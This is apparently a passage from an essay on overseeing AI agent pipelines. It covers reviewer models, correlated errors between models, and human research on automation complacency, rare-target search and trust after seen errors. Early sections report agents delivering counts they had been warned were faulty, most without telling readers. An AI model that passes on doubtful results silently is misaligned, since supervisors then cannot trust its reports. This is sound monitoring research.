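The judge needed both the results of the extra queries and the power to block a flagged count. With those results, it flagged 82.4 percent of runs with a fault and 13.9 percent of runs without one. But when its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of flagged runs.

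The agents had noticed the problem, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The other 60 percent gave readers no hint of it. Allowing the agents to give no number greatly reduced errors on average, which suggests that they understood the warning but treated a number as required. But the benefit varied by model, with error rates still ranging from 0 to 59 percent.

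Withholding the count took the decision away from the agent. It left accuracy at 84.9 percent when the API worked. When the API was faulty, nearly 96 percent of runs ended without a number, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. The harness mostly turned silent failures into reported ones. If a quarter of runs had a fault, an agent with no check would answer 90 percent of its tasks and get about a quarter of those answers wrong. With withholding, it would answer 67 percent and get 3.3 percent of them wrong. The sales manager would probably prefer withholding for calculating commissions.

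Using a stronger model was not enough to prevent these errors. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4 percent of faulty runs, more than the open models' average. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3 percent, but two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, still gave wrong counts in 53.9 and 63.2 percent of cases after a warning. Withholding reduced the rate to 1.4 percent or less for all three.

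Dip and colleagues also built a version that repaired a suspect count by another route instead of withholding it. They tried both versions on 216 cases with new kinds of fault. The repairing version returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. The withholding version returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, and gave no number in the other 122 cases. All 53 wrong counts came from faults its check could not detect.

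Agents ignore evidence in other kinds of task as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. Claude annotated the traces and no person checked a sample, so the exact counts are uncertain.

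A plain text search in the same study found that in 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. No reviewer inside the pipeline could have caught this problem.

### Errors that different models share

An obvious way to get an independent reviewer is to use a different model. Whether this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, which is an old question about software. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers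 ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have coincided on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle. The angle is either 0 or 180 degrees when they do, and more than one student forgot the same case.

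Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch mostly individual slips, so the faults that survive are more often misunderstandings that many people share. This explanation also applies to reviewers. If it is right, checking would raise the proportion of shared errors in the finished work, as it does for errors that are hard to detect.

Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the study. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification and 48 programs from five agent systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents computed the circle that passes through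 three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in different programming languages.

Other recent measurements agree that models share errors, though the amount varies with the task and the models.

- **Programming.** Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, votes achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.
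- **Multiple-choice questions.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. Random picking is a low standard, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
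- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. The bias was especially strong for models from the same company as the judge.

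A team can still choose a reviewer that is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent across four example pairs. Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee a low rate, so a team would have to measure the overlap on its own tasks.

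### What reviewers add

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion but don't remove it. When Ron and colleagues took majority votes within every possible group of three of their 48 programs, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones can outvote, so a team that had already removed that program would gain less. Voting also raised the share with no failures, from 56 percent of single programs to 68 percent of groups.

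Reviewers can do better than voters when they use evidence that the first agent overlooked. The judge that could block results cut wrong answers from about 71 to 6 percent once it had the extra queries. Wang and colleagues' annotating model estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have detected and acted on the error in 74 percent of the failed runs they studied. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, and the experiments by Dip and colleagues suggest that it would also need the power to stop the agent.

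### When a rejection is worth reporting

Shared errors affect a reviewer's approvals much more than its rejections. Suppose the sales model and its reviewer are each wrong on 10 percent of reports, and the reviewer works out the figures itself and approves the report if they match. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is wrong on a tenth of the reports the model got wrong. When both are wrong, suppose their figures match a third of the time. If the two share errors, suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong on half of the reports the model got wrong, and that their wrong figures match 60 percent of the time.

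| Per 1,000 reports | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 813 | 880 |
| Approved but wrong | 3 | 30 |
| Rejected | 187 | 120 |
| Rejected and really wrong | 97 | 70 |

When the model and its reviewer share errors, the reviewer approves nine times as many wrong reports. A rejection remains about as informative, since the report is wrong in 58 percent of rejections, compared with 52 percent when errors are independent. The reviewer also rejects fewer reports, so the pair's log would look better to a manager who counted rejections.

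How much a rejection should worry a supervisor also depends on how common faults are. The judge with the extra queries flagged faulty runs about six times as often as clean ones. Two thirds of its flags would be correct if a quarter of runs had a fault, but only 11 percent would be if one run in fifty did.

A failed exact check is stronger evidence of an error than a model's objection. If the data did not change between queries and no records had missing values, counts that do not add up mean that the service did not answer the queries as sent. A supervisor would learn more from a short list of such failures than from every objection a model raised. The list should also show whether the agent replaced each rejected figure or delivered it anyway, because the delivered ones need attention sooner.

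Reviewers also need to record the evidence for their approvals. If the reviewer in the file-reading task had recorded that it checked only whether the function worked, a person reading the approval could have seen that nobody had checked which files users could reach.

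## Experiments on how people monitor reliable automation

When a pipeline corrects most of its own errors, its supervisor has to find the few that remain. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1980s, mostly by having people monitor a machine that usually works correctly in a simulated cockpit or control room.

### Engine gauges and divided attention

In an early experiment from 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on conflicting courses. Some had a computer aid that pointed out conflicts, but it failed twice, once early in the session and once late. They still found the conflicts about as reliably as people without an aid, although they reacted more slowly to the first failure.

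Thackray and Touchstone's participants had nothing else to do, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) kept people busier in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to track a moving target by hand, manage the fuel supply and watch engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. A program dealt with most malfunctions, and people had to step in when it missed one.

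For some participants, the program caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56 or about 88 percent. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People noticed 82 percent of the program's misses when its reliability alternated but only 33 percent when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, people noticed nearly every miss, and the program's reliability made no difference.

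Averaged over both levels, the program caught about 72 of every 100 malfunctions, whether its reliability was constant or changing, and left the other 28 to the person. At the detection rates above, people with a constant program would miss about 19 of those 28, and people with a changing program would miss about 5.

This comparison concerns whether reliability was constant, not how high it was, because the constant group included people whose program missed nearly half of all malfunctions. In another study from 1993, May and colleagues varied the level of reliability. People noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer than people who monitored by hand.

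Real automation may fail far less often than any of these programs. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people in 30-minute sessions in which the automation failed only once. Many of those who also had other tasks missed the failure, and more people missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Outside the laboratory, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice for more than a day that the ship's navigation system had lost its satellite signal.

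Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and again found poor monitoring among people whose automation had constant, high reliability. In a related study the same year, they found that an explanation of the automation's behaviour, which Lee and See would call process information, reduced the problem.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that both experts and beginners show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A sales manager who reads the Monday report between meetings is therefore more prone to complacency than someone whose whole job is to check it.

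### Training with failures

If people monitor badly because they rarely see a machine fail, letting them see failures might help. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Engineering students ran a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for the student to carry out to fix it. Tank levels, gas flows and other readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student had looked at.

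During training, the researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten training faults, and an experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about the misses. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The results cover 23 students because the researchers excluded one who did not follow instructions.

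| | Warned only | Warned and met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in another. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the groups are too small to estimate it precisely.

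By the second missed alarm, the students who had only heard a warning did about as well as the others, most likely because they had learned from the first one what the others had learned in training. But they learned it only after the system had reached an extremely critical state, since Bahner and colleagues counted an alarm as overlooked only if the student had not reacted before then.

Neither group's experience helped with the wrong diagnosis. Students who had encountered missed alarms checked the readings more when everything seemed quiet, which is how to catch a missed alarm. Catching a wrong diagnosis requires comparing it with the relevant readings after an alarm has sounded, and both groups looked at about 60 percent of those readings. The aid's diagnoses had been right throughout training, so only the general warning had given either group a reason to doubt them.

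An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm had sounded. Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity desirable, because people should distrust the function that fails and not the whole machine. The specificity also means training has to include a failure of every function that might fail.

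For someone who supervises agents, this suggests that the kind of error a person has met matters more than the number.

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had requested every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so looking at more readings would not have helped them.

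### Rare errors

Error correction also makes the remaining errors rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

A person can miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they demand more evidence before answering yes. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures these two things separately. If H is the share of targets a person finds and F the share of empty images in which the person wrongly reports one, then

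d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the person distinguishes targets better, and a higher c means that the person needs more evidence to say yes.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with photographs of everyday objects, among which people had to find a tool. Their average rates give these values:

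| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

As tools became rarer, people could still tell them from other objects equally well but were less willing to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

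The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of saying no. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the problem for people who rarely learn whether they were right. But a manager who recomputes the totals every Monday and finds them correct does get this kind of feedback.

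Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of the misses came from pressing the wrong key by mistake. Their participants answered in under three seconds on average, and "no" was nearly always the right answer. The researchers gave a second group of ten people a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8, 19 and 27 percent of tools as the tools became rarer, much like the first group. After corrections, it missed 4, 10 and 10 percent, and the remaining increase could have been due to chance. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct their answers.

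A supervisor who spends several minutes on a report is unlikely to approve it by accident. Radiologists are a closer comparison, since they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. One large laboratory study of radiologists from 2003 found no significant effect of rarity. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested breast cancer specialists by adding 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening. They spread the scans over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The two settings differed in other ways too, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study, but the result suggests that the effect of rarity isn't limited to hurried students.

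How often people catch a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing a game looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item in luggage. They found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The manager could easily miss a refund mistake that reaches them twice a year, even if they find typing errors every week.

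These findings don't justify leaving errors in a pipeline to help the supervisor notice them. At the miss rates in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss 50 tools if half the images contained one, 19 if 10 percent did, and 6 if 2 percent did. As tools became rarer, the share missed tripled, but the number missed fell by almost 90 percent. This supports people who judge a pipeline by its results, as long as the errors that remain are no more harmful than those it removed.

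### Planted errors

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This method also increased false alarms.

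In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the work instead of presenting them in bursts, as Wolfe and colleagues had. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and 10 percent of 250 regular displays contained one. The researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and circled it after each answer. Students found more of the Ts in the regular displays, with no increase in false alarms, and took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display had none. Bursts worked equally well.

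In a further experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. The benefit for each letter rose with how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at shapes that resembled the planted letter but did not search more thoroughly overall. Planted targets therefore had much the same limitation as Bahner and colleagues' training, which used a simulated spacecraft.

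Many countries already require something similar at airports, where a system inserts images of weapons into scans of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener they weren't real. It is mainly meant to train screeners and measure their performance. However, planted cases may not be the best use of a checker's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that they did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

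A company could plant errors in some of the sales manager's reports, as long as someone removed any the manager missed before anyone used the figures. Planting refund mistakes would make the manager more alert to refunds. Leaving out regions would be easier to automate, but would probably only help the manager notice missing regions. To choose well between them, the company would need to know which errors its pipeline tends to make. The log of corrections is an obvious source, although it is biased towards errors that are easy to catch.

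### Visible failures and repaired errors

People in all of these experiments could have noticed the failures that the researchers counted, because the gauges showed the malfunction, the scan showed the tumour, and the spacecraft's readings showed the fault. In the simulation used by Bahner and colleagues, students also saw the faults that the aid handled well, because each one set off an alarm and the student carried out the repair. None of the experiments included an error that the machine repaired out of the person's sight, as the pipeline did in the sales run.

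The experiments suggest two possible effects of a line such as "the first draft counted refunds as sales". It might work like a missed alarm in training, from which the manager learns where to look next time. Or it might work like the warning that Bahner and colleagues gave to everyone, after which 8 of 10 students still overlooked the first missed alarm. The line is more specific than that warning, but it also includes the good news that the reviewer caught the mistake, whereas the students who met failures in training learned that the aid could leave a fault for them to find.

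To test this, researchers would need to give two groups of supervisors identical finished reports and give only one group a list of the repaired errors. They would then leave two errors in the reports, one of a kind on the list and one of a different kind. If the list works like the training, the group that received it should catch the listed kind of error more often than the other group does, but not the unlisted kind. The researchers would also need to count how many correct reports each group rejected, because even a single visible error can sharply reduce trust.

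### When looking less is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with other duties who checks a gauge every fifteen seconds will miss one in three warnings that last ten seconds. If the other duties justify that interval, the person is doing the job as well as anyone could. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should first work out how often a person ought to look, and call someone complacent only for looking less often than that.

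The objection can explain part of the 1993 results. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people had good reason to do it constantly because it took no time from other work. With three tasks, each look at the gauges took time from tracking and fuel management, so it made sense to look less often.

For the sales manager, the simplest version of such a standard compares the cost of a check with the harm it can prevent. If q is the chance that a report is wrong, L the harm a wrong report does, and k the cost of a check that would find any error, then checking is worthwhile when

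qL > k

If a check takes ten minutes and 30 percent of reports are wrong, checking saves time on average when a missed error would take more than 33 minutes to fix. If the pipeline corrects most of its errors and only 4 percent of reports are wrong, that threshold rises to 250 minutes. A manager may then be sensible to stop checking the weekly overview, but should probably still check commissions.

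Researchers have answered the objection by measuring what people look at as well as what they miss. Bahner and colleagues compared the readings each student requested with a list of those needed to verify the diagnosis. Most students checked incompletely, and those who checked least were more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. But the list can't settle whether a complete check was worth the time when the aid's diagnoses had until then always been right.

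In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the most efficient way to divide attention in the flight simulation. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did not justify looking at the gauges less. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had used a less efficient strategy than other participants, as one would expect if they were complacent. However, their strategy became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should grow as people get used to a machine that works. Poor monitoring in these experiments is well established, but how much of it counts as complacency is still open.

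Any such standard also requires the supervisor to know q, and error correction makes changes in q hard to see. Pipeline B from the earlier example delivers errors in 1 percent of tasks. If the manager loses 400 minutes to each undetected error, a ten-minute check prevents an average loss of 4 minutes, so the manager is right to skip it. If B's checker then gets worse, as in that example, and the delivered error rate rises to 5 percent, a check prevents an average loss of 20 minutes. But a manager who no longer checks cannot learn this from the reports.

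By checking one report in ten, the manager would detect the change slowly, receiving 200 reports on average before finding a wrong one. Planting errors in drafts would reveal it much faster, because the checker used to catch 47 or 48 of every 50 planted errors and would now catch 37 or 38.

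## Experiments on showing people the machine's errors

If a pipeline reported the errors it had repaired, its supervisor could learn where to check its work. But people who see a machine make mistakes sometimes stop using it even when they would do worse without it, so such reports could also do harm.

### Trust after a seen error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students decided, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted, so the explanation did not help them tell good aids from bad ones.

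*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave this reaction its usual name, reports a larger set of five experiments in which 2,367 people were asked to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. In the first experiment, people used business students' application files to predict each student's performance as a percentile of the class. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

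The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger in tasks about students and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

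People in the first experiment also guessed how often each forecaster came within five percentiles. The true rates follow from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| What people had seen | Guess for the model | Guess for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Own results only | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| Model's results only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| True rate | 17.8% | 13.8% |

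People who had seen the model's results judged its performance more accurately than people who had not, though they were still too optimistic. But choosing well depended on comparing the model's performance with their own, not just on judging the model accurately. People who had seen both their own results and the model's guessed on average that the model was about 5 points better, close to the true difference of 4, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. They gave these guesses after choosing, so the guesses may not reflect what they believed when they chose.

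A sales manager who reads that the pipeline's first draft counted refunds as sales could judge the pipeline too harshly. Its reports should be compared with those the manager or a colleague would otherwise write, but nobody sends the manager a list of errors in those.

The size of the effect varied. In the largest experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 55 percent of those who had seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not. In a smaller version of the same experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance.

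The choice was also all or nothing, whereas a manager can accept a report and change one figure. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. But letting people adjust forecasts doesn't necessarily improve the calibration of their reliance. In another forecasting experiment, people saw an algorithm's forecast and could then submit any number. Without a practice round, they relied about equally on good and bad algorithms. After practice, they relied less on both.

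### Replications and obvious mistakes

Later experiments have not always found that people abandon a machine that errs. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) offered people daily financial advice from either a human expert or an algorithm. At first, people followed the two about equally, 56 and 58 percent of the time. Over a week of good advice, the algorithm gained a lead of about 16 points. The advice failed on day 7, and people then followed both at roughly the starting rates, rather than turning from the algorithm to the human. By day 10 some trust had returned, and people followed the algorithm 65 percent of the time and the human 58 percent, a difference that could be chance.

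In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through a series of forecasts that included bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Other studies use the same term for a general reluctance to accept machine advice, whether or not people have seen the machine err. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from more than 76,000 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depended strongly on context. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found that people did not prefer answers labelled as human to those labelled as a chatbot's. Neither result settles how people respond after seeing a machine make an error.

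The kind of mistake may explain much of the disagreement. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise recognise with confidence. Such mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally wrong but less obvious ones. This held for a model that estimated quantities and for a language model that solved reasoning problems. In both cases people also avoided another person who had made the same blatant mistake, so the reaction may have less to do with machines than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests.

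That finding suggests a problem with showing supervisors a full log of corrections. As in the earlier example, such a log may consist mostly of easy errors, although most of the errors that get through are hard. Many errors that are easy for a checker to catch are also obvious to a person. A manager who read the log might therefore see mostly the kind of mistake that destroys trust fastest, and lose trust over errors that seldom reach the finished reports. This is an inference, because the experiments showed people uncorrected errors.

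### When the error comes and how the task ends

A supervisor's trust also depends on features of an error that have little to do with the machine's reliability. Sanchez complained in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that automation research had looked mainly at the error rate and almost completely ignored how errors were spread over time.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch a classifier label 14 images, either for military security or for social media moderation. For most participants, the classifier made only one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The researchers varied whether the mistake was minor or severe and whether it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

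Average trust was 3.27 in the minor-error conditions and 3.03 in the severe ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the end rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media setting, none of the differences was statistically significant.

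People have good reason to care how severe an error is, because worse errors do more harm, but less reason to care when it occurs. The classifier was right on 13 of 14 images wherever its one mistake fell, and a single late mistake is weak evidence that it was getting worse. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of timing by arranging outputs so that the last ones are good. But they measured the trust people reported, not whether anyone would have stopped using the classifier.

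In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's trust in an automated aid fell further after the aid made an error if their own final answer was also wrong. The 75 participants tried to recognise images they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they gave a first answer, received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust.

Recovered errors end well by definition, so each one might reduce trust less than a delivered error. But in that experiment the person had to avoid the aid's error, whereas a pipeline repairs its own. A manager might conclude from the repair that the reviewer works, or from the faulty first draft that the model doesn't. Both conclusions would be right, so a list of repairs alone gives little guidance about what to do.

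### Warnings that need no action

Hospitals have long dealt with machines that report too much. After many alarms that needed no action, staff tend to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent false.

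In laboratory experiments, many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found this in 1995 with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, though a minority of people responded to all of them or to none. Matching is often a poor strategy, even though it looks like calibration. If a quarter of alarms are true and nothing else distinguishes them, someone who answers a quarter at random will deal with only a quarter of the real problems, and three in four of their responses will still go to false alarms. Answering every alarm is better if a missed problem does enough harm, and answering none is better if it doesn't. People who can check an alarm against other evidence before acting can do better than by answering all or none.

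In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), people did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. When the aid often missed problems, people watched the system more closely while the aid was silent. When the aid often gave false alarms, people responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less, and their overall performance suffered more.

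False alarms don't always make professionals ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings that aircraft might come too close, 45 percent of them false. Control centres with more false warnings had more warnings without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true warnings or reacted to them later. Controllers could see the traffic themselves and had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the warning. A manager with only a finished report has no such independent view of the work.

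Applying this to a feed of recovered errors is an extrapolation. An entry about a repaired refund mistake is true, but like a false alarm, it usually requires no action. In the earlier example of 100 runs, 24 ended in recovery and 2 in a reported failure. If the feed listed both under the same heading, only 2 of its 26 entries, or 8 percent, would need immediate attention. A manager who opened 8 percent of the entries, without knowing which were which, would open two and have an 85 percent chance of missing both reported failures. Listing the two kinds of entry separately would avoid this.

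The absence of entries in such a feed could also mislead. The four silent failures in that example might have no entries, because the checker noticed nothing. A manager who had learned to assume that reports without entries were correct would be least careful with some of the reports that were wrong. If the manager later discovered one of these, the experiments with misses suggest that they would check reports without entries more closely, at least for a while.

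### Uncertainty and corrections

Disclosure can make a supervisor more cautious about every result, or it can help them tell right results from wrong ones. In signal detection theory, greater caution changes the threshold c, while better discrimination raises d′. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports are wrong and a manager has time to check 100. A random check of 100 would find 4 wrong reports on average. A general warning that the system makes mistakes might persuade the manager to check 200, which would find 8 for twice the work. If the system instead marked 100 reports as doubtful and these included half of the wrong ones, the manager could find 20 by checking only those.

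Statements of uncertainty can help people spot a model's errors when they vary with the model's confidence in each answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants in this study rated answers but did not have to rely on them for their own work.

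Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested how people respond when a system expresses uncertainty. They gave 404 people medical questions and, in some conditions, answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. A drop in trust can therefore be an improvement if people mainly lose trust in the wrong answers.

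*"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) found that making a system less reliable could have a similar benefit. In two experiments with more than 500 people each, explanations and controls in a recommendation system led to overtrust, and poorer recommendations reduced it by leaving people to use their own judgement. In another study, with 119 people and simulated robots, lower reliability helped people calibrate their trust because they could recognise several wrong signals. This supports the idea that people learn from visible errors, but a company that made its system less reliable would get worse results. A record of repaired errors would avoid that problem, if people learned as much from it.

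A statement that the system has corrected itself is harder to use than a statement of doubt, because it may suggest either that the system is reliable or that it is prone to error. News corrections pose a similar problem. Freitag and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. Newspapers correct errors that readers have already seen, so reporting an error that was fixed before delivery may damage trust less.

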